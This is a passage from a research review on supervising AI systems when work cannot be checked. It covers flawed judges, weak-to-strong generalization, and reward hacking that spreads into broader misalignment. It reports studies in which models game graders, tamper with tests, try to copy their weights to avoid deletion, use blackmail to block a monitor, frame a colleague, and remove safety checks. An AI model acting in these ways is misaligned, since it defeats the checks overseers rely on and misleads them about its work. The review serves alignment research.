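Here Rₒ is the flawed overseer's reward, Rᵣ is the reward an unflawed overseer would give, and α controls how strongly training encourages deception. In one set of runs, the overseer ignored one of the four bad words. Setting α to 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 words per clue, but the overseer's score by only about 0.05. When the clue-giver had to list its target words, the researchers needed a more negligent overseer and an α of 0.75 to produce a visible effect.

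A method that still works under this pressure is less likely to have succeeded only because the model never tried to exploit the judge. But the formula includes Rᵣ, so researchers can apply this pressure only where they have a trusted standard.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can correctly reject a wrong answer for a mistaken reason. Suppose two reviewers each reject 80 of 100 faulty reports written by a model (the numbers are invented). One finds the real error in 75 of them. The other finds it in 30 and rejects the other 50 because the writing is careless. An experiment that counts only verdicts would give both reviewers the same score. If training then teaches the model to write carefully without fixing its errors, the first reviewer should still catch about 75 faulty reports, but the second might catch only 30.

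Something like this may have happened to Wen and colleagues' evaluators. They often began by looking for code likely to crash on unusual inputs. This shortcut was useful with the original model, but the trained model made fewer such mistakes, and the evaluators missed its other errors.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges identify the actual error in *FindTheFlaws*. They collected long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but it was worse at identifying the first error, a difference that scoring only their verdicts would have hidden.

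The hardest test used arguments about whether a program was correct. Each argument reached the right verdict but misidentified what was wrong with the program. The best model found the flaw in the argument only 40% of the time, and human experts only 26%. The scoring may partly explain these low rates, since experts often disagreed about how to describe an error, and an AI model decided whether two descriptions matched. But when Recchia and colleagues reviewed common failures, they found that both people and models often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right verdict.

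Experimenters who know the answer can learn more by asking judges to say what is wrong and scoring their reasons as well as their verdicts. Experimenters can test some reasons even when they can't check the work as a whole. For example, if a reviewer complains that a report leaves out an experiment the agent ran, they can compare the report with the agent's records.

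## Do results from weak supervisors and easier tasks carry over?

A model trained on a judge's verdicts might copy the judge's mistakes. It might also learn what the judge was trying to reward, and become better at the task than the judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this at OpenAI by training a large model on a small model's verdicts. The small model stands in for people, and the large model stands in for a future system that knows more than people do.

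### Learning from a weaker model

The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers train a small model on correct answers to a task, then use it to label new examples. Many of its labels are wrong.
2. They train a large model on those labels without showing it the correct answers.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

If the large model in step 2 beats the small one, weak-to-strong generalization has occurred. PGR, the measure that Leike relies on, is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

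PGR = (A₂ − A₁) / (A₃ − A₁)

A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies of the models from steps 1, 2 and 3. If they were 60%, 75% and 85%, PGR would be 15/25, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the wrong labels did not lower its accuracy. Because PGR is a ratio, accuracies of 60%, 61.8% and 62% would give 0.9, even though the large model improved on its supervisor by less than two percentage points.

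Burns and colleagues expected some improvement because a large model learns a great deal from pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text, so the labels only have to draw out an ability the model already has. They tested this on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | PGR after simple training on weak labels | Effect of using a larger student |
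|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | PGR fell |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little or no benefit |

The language results alone would have been a poor predictor of results on the other two tasks. The chatbot task had the worst results, and it is arguably the closest of the three to uncheckable work because its only ground truth is what people preferred.

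Changes to the training helped, but no single change worked everywhere. Rewarding the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the gap between models was widest. Training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped on chess puzzles but brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on the chatbot task. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times while developing them, which would not be possible with an uncheckable task.

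### Two advantages that a real case would lack

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment differs from people supervising a more capable system. One is how easily a model can imitate its supervisor's errors. Models that learn from human writing become good at predicting what people think and say, so a future system could learn to give the answer its human supervisor would give. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did. This difference probably makes the measured PGR too high.

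Some copying did occur. In the chatbot task, when the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on the chatbot task and 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers.

The type of error matters too. If reviewers wrongly approve one report in five at random, a model can't predict which ones and may learn what good reports have in common. If they wrongly approve every report with a confident tone, the model can learn to sound confident. Early experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that models generalize better when their supervisor's errors are hard to imitate.

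The other difference is that pretraining data already contain human answers. Simple science questions like those in one of the language tasks almost certainly appear on the web in some form, so the large model may have been trained on good human answers to them. A future system might have to work out things that no one has written down, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out. This also makes today's results look too good. Burns and colleagues found one encouraging exception, in which a newer model that had learned from pictures without any labels far outperformed the old image classifier that supervised it.

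Both differences raise PGR, so they can't cancel out. A success in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a system more capable than people. A failure is stronger evidence that it wouldn't, because the method failed even with two advantages that the real case would lack. But a failure is evidence only against that method, and a better one might succeed.

Later theoretical work supports the concern about systematic errors. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a pretrained student first improves and then stops at a level set by its supervisor's bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in an idealised setting, neither training on weak labels nor using them as hints to write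 better ones leads the student to the right answer, even with unlimited data. A different procedure does, but it is impractical for real tasks.

A supervisor may also have to label data unlike its training data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and then had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of them, the strong model trained on its labels did worse than the supervisor. Their remedy combines several weak supervisors and learns which to rely on, and it beat other methods by over 30% on unfamiliar data. It depends on some supervisors being better than others, so it would do little to correct an error they all share.

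### Methods that AI agents found

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether AI agents could find better methods for learning from a weak supervisor, and whether those methods would carry over to other tasks. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 each started from a different broad idea, ran their own experiments and shared findings on a forum. A remote server held the correct answers and scored each attempt by PGR. The task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, with two small Qwen models as supervisor and student.

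Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. So the poor result on this kind of task in 2023 did not rule out success with other methods, although the models and data were different. However, the 0.97 is the best of many attempts, and the agents could submit as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test.

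The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

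A trial on a production model was less successful. The researchers tested the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data on which chat replies people found helpful. The improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical report gives its PGR as 0.78, well below the best.

The method first asks the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders. It uses the strength and stability of those preferences to estimate which of the supervisor's labels are likely to be wrong, corrects them, trains the student on the corrected set and repeats the process. On the production data, the student's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, which may explain why the method failed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they asked for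 the preferences too simply, because the student had to choose immediately, without reasoning first. They add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets, so an idea transfers only if those features are present.

That explanation could help with uncheckable tasks, because developers can measure how strong and stable a model's preferences are without knowing the right answers. Weak preferences would be a reason to doubt that the method will work, but strong ones would be weaker evidence that it will, because a model can be confident and wrong.

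### Shortcuts that pass a new test

Researchers often use data that differ from a model's training data to test whether it has learned a shortcut. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this for all three tasks. For mathematics, they used problems from a different competition, and for code, they used harder problems than those in training.

The agents found shortcuts that scored well on both the original and the changed tests. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so the student could ignore its supervisor and choose that answer. In code, they grouped solutions by which AI model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. The shortcuts probably still worked on the changed tests because they depended on how the candidate answers had been produced, while the changes were to the problems.

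The researchers had already removed some patterns that agents might exploit, for example by balancing right and wrong solutions at each level of difficulty. But they did not predict any of the shortcuts the agents used. They tried to block these as they appeared, but the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used shortcuts. The researchers kept mathematics and code out of the agents' main search because both were so easy to exploit.

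A successful transfer test rules out only the shortcuts that would stop working under the change being tested. For example, testing on harder code problems could reveal that a model had memorised easy ones, but not that it relies on recognising the style of a reliable programmer.

### Fixes for ten alignment failures

In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) found that the agents' work carried over much better. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers tested the results on another benchmark that they had withheld from the agents, then applied the best methods to larger models.

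Each percentage below is the share of the gap between the original and perfect scores that the best method closed, measured on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

| Failure | Gap closed | How the withheld benchmark differed | Size of larger model relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
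| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent using tools | 2× |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | A new family of disguises | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of the search | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same collection | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking whether summaries match their sources | 2.7× |
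| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pushback from the user | 2× |

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved performance on the withheld benchmark, and the gains persisted when the researchers trained larger models the same way. Almost all the comparisons in Petri, an automated auditing tool, also showed improvement. In these runs, no agent had tried to optimise the Petri scores, and the researchers didn't use the scores to select methods.

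One reason for the better transfer may be that the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once. The score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. The researchers also had another model inspect each method's code before the agents could run it and reject methods that used benchmark data. A later review found attempted cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a lucky score.

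Some of the withheld tests gave stronger evidence than others, because new games from the same collection are a smaller change than moving from single prompts to an agent that uses tools. The larger models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the study did not repeat the jump from a tiny model to Claude Sonnet 4, where the earlier method had failed.

Chen and colleagues also ran a trial closer to production, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 developed its solution directly on the early Opus model and used the audit scores to improve that solution. The trial therefore shows that an agent can fix measured problems in a near-production model, but it didn't test whether a fix developed on another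 model would transfer to one.

The researchers acknowledge several things they did not measure:

- They didn't test open-ended research or other work that is hard to supervise. All the failures had public benchmarks or automated audits, which are themselves only proxies for how a model behaves in actual use.
- They didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers would need to know this, because such training may itself encourage cheating.
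- They checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check was too imprecise to reject a method unless the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points.

Anthropic adds that some failures are so rare or new that nobody has a benchmark for them. The study is good evidence that a remedy can carry over from one checkable test of a failure to another. How far a remedy would carry over to uncheckable work is still unknown, because every test in the study needed some way to recognise the failure.

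### From easy tasks to hard ones

Developers could avoid bad labels on hard tasks by training a model only on tasks that people can label well and hoping that it behaves the same way on the rest. In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed an experiment to test whether honesty generalizes like this. People who don't speak French could train a model to answer questions about French texts, for example about their tone, by rejecting answers that seem implausible or contradict one another. French speakers could then check whether the answers were true.

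A critic of the proposal doubted that such checks would single out honesty, because a model could give coherent but often inaccurate answers. Christiano replied that to stay coherent under every check, a model would need to understand what the questions mean to people, which would make honesty much more plausible. The critic also noted that French is a fairly easy case for English speakers, who recognise many of its roots and much of its grammar, while people might have no such help with an AI system's internal language.

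Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, proposed using many such comparisons together. They likened this to testing aircraft parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers before a flight. A training method that generalizes correctly across many known changes of task is more likely to do so when nobody can check. However, engineers can check wind-tunnel results against real flights, which isn't possible for an uncheckable task.

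The researchers built 69 pairs of tasks and trained reward models on one task in each pair to choose the response that better followed an instruction. Some models did very well on the other task in their pair. One trained to judge Python programs chose correctly on 84% of questions about American history, where guessing would score 50%. But further tests suggested that the models had often not learned to judge whether a response followed the instruction. They preferred text that resembled ordinary internet writing, which was usually the better response. When a prompt offered $100 for answering incorrectly, models trained on standard examples often chose wrongly.

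To separate what training had added from what a model would have done anyway, Clymer and colleagues defined a measure called differential elicitation:

DE = (S − Z) / T

S is accuracy on the target task after training on the source task. Z is accuracy on the target task without that training, when the model picks the response to which it assigns the higher probability as text. T is an estimate of the best accuracy the model could reach on the target task if it also trained on that task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 80%, Z is 76% and T is 90%. The model reaches 89% of its estimated best accuracy, but DE is only 0.04 because the model would have done almost as well without the training. An accuracy of 80% would therefore be little evidence that anything had transferred.

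Methods that draw on a model's internal representations generalized better than ordinary training, but on six of the 15 hardest pairs they performed close to chance or worse.

More recent studies disagree about how well training on easy tasks improves performance on hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions from the answers of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing:

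P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, and β is the question's difficulty. P is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty and 0.88 when ability exceeds difficulty by 2.

One study divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. This contradicts a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues, who found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard problems as training on hard data.

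Part of the disagreement is about what counts as easy. Hase and colleagues relied partly on human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues found that most such measures have little connection with how difficult a task is for models, which their own measure captures better. But when people supply the labels, it also matters what people find easy to check, and the human measures may be more relevant to that.

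The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues trained models only to reproduce given answers, and some of their levels contained fewer than 100 questions. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that every method it tested except this one improved performance on hard cases after training on easy ones, and that reinforcement learning worked best. But when the same procedure was represented differently, transfer was close to zero or negative. A model can thus handle a longer version of a familiar problem and still fail when the problem appears in another form.

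### Why harder is not the same as uncheckable

The difficulty of a task doesn't determine how easy it is to check. Finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the answer. An agent may find it easy to say whether it read a file before summarising it, but nobody can check what it says if there is no record. Overclaiming is often a failure on a task like this, which is easy to do but impossible to check. The agent may find an honest report easy to write, so its performance on harder problems is little evidence of whether it will write one.

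There is a further problem with using hard tasks as a substitute. Suppose a model could have learned either to give the correct answer or to give the answer that its judge will accept. The two rules lead to the same behaviour wherever the judge is right:

| Situation | Model that gives correct answers | Model that gives accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task with a reliable answer key | Correct | Correct |
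| Hard task with a reliable answer key | Correct | Correct |
| Task on which the judge is mistaken | Correct | Repeats the judge's mistake |

A model could therefore move from easy to very hard mathematics without showing which rule it follows. Weak-to-strong experiments are more informative here because the supervisor makes mistakes that researchers can identify. To test both problems together, researchers would need tasks that are harder than the training tasks and that the judge gets wrong in a known way.

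Real uncheckable data can cause trouble in other ways that ordinary benchmarks hide. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that train on easy labelled tasks and methods that use no correct labels at all. They changed the data in three ways:

- They included features that a model might find more noticeable than truth. In one dataset of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were true.
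- They made the training data unbalanced, as they would be if almost all the examples were safe and nobody knew which ones were not.
- They mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics.

No method performed reliably well on any of these challenges. The value judgements are especially relevant to fuzzy research questions, because a benchmark of only answerable questions can't test whether a model withholds judgement when it should.

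Methods that use no correct labels also depend on the model already having the right concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows this with pairs of poems, where the experimenters privately defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, as they had predicted, because the idea of a good poem doesn't suggest that rule. "Sound safety research" is presumably a more natural concept, but a model might instead use a similar one, such as research that resembles published papers.

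Consistency can't show which concept a model has learned. In the same study, people labelled examples of a task on which models far outperform them, and their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several predictors, and adding labelled easy tasks to methods that otherwise use no labels, hoping that one source of information would correct another. Both approaches sometimes helped, but not reliably.

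## Does cheating learned on checkable tasks spread to other tasks?

Remedies that work on one test of a failure sometimes work on another, and researchers have also studied whether the failure itself spreads. They teach a model to exploit the graders of checkable tasks, then compare its behaviour on different tasks with that of a model that never learned to cheat. If the model learned only to game tests, the two should behave much the same on tasks without tests, but if it acquired a more general disposition to misbehave, it should misbehave in other ways on those tasks.

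Much of this work looks for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after training on one narrow fault. Betley and colleagues coined the term in 2025, after they trained models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Many developers have accidentally rewarded models for cheating, though few would deliberately train one on insecure code.

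### Training on examples of harmless cheating

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, tested whether harmless cheating has a similar effect. They collected 1,073 short conversations covering 35 low-stakes tasks, such as writing a function, an email or a readable summary. In each conversation, the user explains how they will score the answer, for example by running a few tests or looking for polite phrases, and the assistant returns poor work that scores well. The researchers removed conversations containing lies or dangerous advice. They then trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models to imitate the remaining examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

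The trained models cheated in new ways. They preferred graders who were likely to overlook poor work, and wrote reward functions that always returned the maximum. In a chess game running on a computer it could control, one trained model tried to hack the game 94% of the time, even when nobody had suggested it. But when told to hack, it succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 27% before training. A control model trained on honest examples had a similar problem, so the cause was probably the short training conversations rather than the cheating.

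GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scoring. It wrote fantasies about dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to avoid deletion. Such behaviour was generally less common than after training on insecure code or harmful medical advice.

But when Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only on the coding examples, broad misalignment did not appear. It appeared when they trained on a wider mixture that included writing tasks, such as poems written to satisfy a crude measure. The coding-only result matters most for extrapolating from checkable tasks. The researchers treat it as some evidence that reinforcement learning on coding alone may be safer, but they note that developers also train models on tasks without such checks.

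Cheating spreads more easily between tasks that resemble each other. Researchers used 8,993 model-written scenarios in an experiment where they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to cheat when this would do only minor harm. Its rate of successful cheating in scenarios where cheating required serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on scenarios without oversight raised the cheating rate from 23% to 50% in scenarios where cheating required evading oversight. But all the scenarios had the same structure, with an explanation of the scoring and a list of available commands.

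### Cheating learned through reinforcement

In ordinary development, models learn to cheat because reinforcement learning rewards it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), using coding environments from the company's own training. They first told the model about some exploits, either through hints in its instructions or by training it on synthetic documents (invented articles and papers) that described them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for using the exploits. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero's 2026 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result as a drastic increase in deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research.

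Outside researchers had no access to Anthropic's models or environments, so they built their own versions. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat, for example by ending the program before any test could run. The models that learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time by the end of training.

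Jose and Stastny's misalignment score averaged eight ratings from Petri audits with the results of two fictional scenarios:

- **Monitor Disruption:** the model learns that a company will soon install a system able to detect misaligned AI. It also has information that it could use for blackmail to prevent this.
- **Frame Colleague:** the model is a trading assistant whose role will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It has the opportunity to fabricate a violation.

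The score rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to cheat. The five runs with hints ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36.

The UK AI Security Institute's results were less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems with three possible exploits. When the instructions described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. But in the runs with the most serious misbehaviour, the average misalignment rate across six tests was only 4.0% to 6.4%.

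With synthetic documents instead of hints, both Olmo models learned to cheat, and their average misalignment rates ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of this misalignment came from one scenario, in which the model could frame a colleague. The worst run framed the colleague 65% of the time but misbehaved at most 5.5% of the time on any other test. A second run of the same model, with only the random seed changed, framed the colleague 39% of the time. Whether cheating caused the misalignment is also less clear for this model, because a control run without exploits became slightly more misaligned too.

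In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a varied collection of coding environments, and the models discovered the exploits themselves, without hints or documents. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment, it replaced the program that ran commands with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models also cheated more in unfamiliar environments. But their misalignment scores were about zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, except on Monitor Disruption, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

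The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them. In new environments, the models tended to stop after trying the first exploit they thought of, missing others that a determined cheater could have found. Their behaviour changed mainly where the scoring was clear or easy to guess. The researchers acknowledge that longer or more varied training might have had a broader effect.

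One researcher who commented on this result said that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to cheat had failed and were never published. If so, the published experiments make the effect look more reliable than it is.

### Spread without malice

A model can become less honest without developing malicious aims. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared two copies of an OpenAI o3-mini model trained on the same kinds of programming task. One copy had a weak grader that didn't detect changes to the tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other copy had a strict grader and almost never tried to cheat.

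Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment measure, a set of 44 questions used to test for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. But the cheating copy was more likely to confidently answer questions that required tools it lacked, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective. Both behaviours increased during training in the cheating copy and decreased in the other. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the copies differed mainly in how strict their grader was.

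GPT-4o showed similar changes after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code that cheated. It also invented more facts about events that happened after its training data ended, but the cheating o3-mini model did not.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for a cause of misalignment inside GPT-4o. This tool separates a model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. They searched for features that became more active when training on bad advice made the model broadly misaligned. One, which they called the "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice.

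Their explanation is that models learn about many kinds of characters during pretraining. Training on bad advice makes the model more likely to write like a character who gives such advice, and so more likely to show that character's other traits.

The toxic-persona feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model trained to cheat than in its control, even though the model trained to cheat scored 0% on the main measure. The feature was less active there than in the broadly misaligned models. In a separate test, it became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared, so it could serve as an early warning.

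However, the feature is weaker evidence about overclaiming. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o increased sabotage of oversight and invented facts, but not confident answers to questions the model lacked the tools to answer. A different feature, associated with one character deceiving another, did increase those answers. Cheating may therefore lead to overclaiming without involving a malicious character. If so, a model could pass tests for malice and still write misleading research reports.

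Learning to cheat can also make a model more responsive to its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims about which coding style graders prefer. In each case, another authority, such as the user, preferred the other style. They then measured:

Grader gap = P(A | grader prefers A, other authority prefers B) − P(A | grader prefers B, other authority prefers A)

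Here P is how often the model uses style A instead of style B. The gap is zero if these beliefs don't affect the model's choice, and positive if the model follows the grader's preference. A version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned cheating less thoroughly.

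Choosing a coding style involves no cheating, so GPT-OSS-120B had learned something broader than a set of exploits. This would matter for uncheckable work, where a model may still have beliefs about what its judge favors.

### Rule-breaking that produces real work

In the experiments above, cheating usually replaced the work that the task required. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) also studied cases where breaking a rule gets more work done. In one task, an agent can complete its jobs within a limit on requests to an outside service, but it earns more by exceeding the limit. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with rewards based only on the task score. The share of attempts in which the model broke the limit and earned more than any permitted strategy allows rose from 12.5% to 70.8%. It also completed more real work, so a developer looking only at output would have seen an improvement.

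Shen's evidence that the violations spread to other kinds of task is weaker:

| Training tasks | Different test task | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of testing and repair task | Publishing automated check results | Attempts that broke a rule | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Software repair and certification | Allocating a limited resource | Profitable violations | 20 of 62 | 28 of 62 |
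| Two resource tasks | Releasing work under changing evidence rules | Tasks completed without a violation | 43 of 64 | 34 of 64 |
| Two resource tasks | The same, with changing permissions as well | Tasks completed without a violation | 27 of 64 | 29 of 64 |

The first three rows show more rule-breaking after training, but the increases are modest, and the last row shows no difference. The two violations in the first row also earned no more than honest work could have.

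### Why the results differ

The four reinforcement-learning experiments that looked for broad misconduct after coding exploits differed in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Models | How the models learned about the exploits | Broad misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Hints or documents | Strong |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints, with documents in some runs | Clear increase |
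| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Hints, documents or both | Inconsistent |
| The experiment without hints or documents | GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 | Discovered them in training | Almost none |

The training method explains part of the difference. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 both became broadly misaligned when researchers repeated Betley and colleagues' experiment on them using supervised fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning can also cause broad misalignment, as it did in Claude and Llama.

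Describing the exploits to the model in advance may matter more. Researchers did this in every experiment that showed clear, broad misconduct. A description might lead the model to connect its tricks with cheating in general and with the kinds of character who cheat, while a model that finds a trick by trial and error might learn only the trick. This is a guess, because nobody in these studies trained the same model in the same environments with and without a description.

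Training on documents can also affect a model before it has learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found that this training alone significantly raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase. Researchers who compare the final model only with the original could therefore mistake an effect of the documents for an effect of cheating.

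Model families also differ in how readily cheating spreads. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models used the new exploits significantly more often only when explicitly asked to hack, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. Yet GPT-OSS-120B showed little or no increase in broad misconduct in the other experiments, so a model that readily carries cheating over to new tests may not become malicious.

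Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measured misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found that the original AI judges sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or academic discussion from open models as misaligned. They replaced these judges with a stricter one, which reduced false alarms but made their misalignment rates hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Changing what the model learns from cheating

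The simplest remedy is to prevent the cheating. When Jose and Stastny fixed the exploits in their environment, training did not produce the same increase in misalignment. But developers can't fix exploits they haven't found, so researchers have also tried to stop cheating from spreading to other tasks.

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it can do so without disobeying its instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this the most reliable remedy they tested. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

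So two models can cheat equally often on coding tests but behave very differently on other tasks, depending on what their instructions said during training. A developer can't tell from a high rate of cheating on coding tests how a model will behave elsewhere.

The evidence for inoculation is mixed. On the two fictional scenarios, Golechha and colleagues saw the most misalignment in runs that used inoculation prompts, but the rates were low and uncertain, and they agreed with a reader that it was hard to draw conclusions from the results. Rogero also points to work by Dubiński and colleagues on how common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

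Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and rated its own cheating more positively. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs.

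The documents could create a new association, though. When other documents linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat began to reason about ethics that way more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add an association more easily than they can break one formed in pretraining, such as the one between cheating and bad character. So asking a model what it thinks about cheating may be a poor way to predict how cheating will affect it.

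Ordinary safety training can remove only some of a model's misbehaviour. According to Rogero, when Anthropic trained its cheating model on human feedback, the misbehaviour disappeared from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested only the chats would have thought the training had worked.

Shen instead subtracted a penalty whenever the model broke a rule:

R = R₀ − λI

R₀ is the task reward, I is 1 if the model broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Obeying the rules is the best strategy only if λ is larger than the extra reward available from breaking them. After this training on resource tasks, the model completed 57 of 64 release tasks without a violation under changing evidence rules, compared with 43 for the original model. Unlike the violations, the benefit carried over clearly to this different kind of task.

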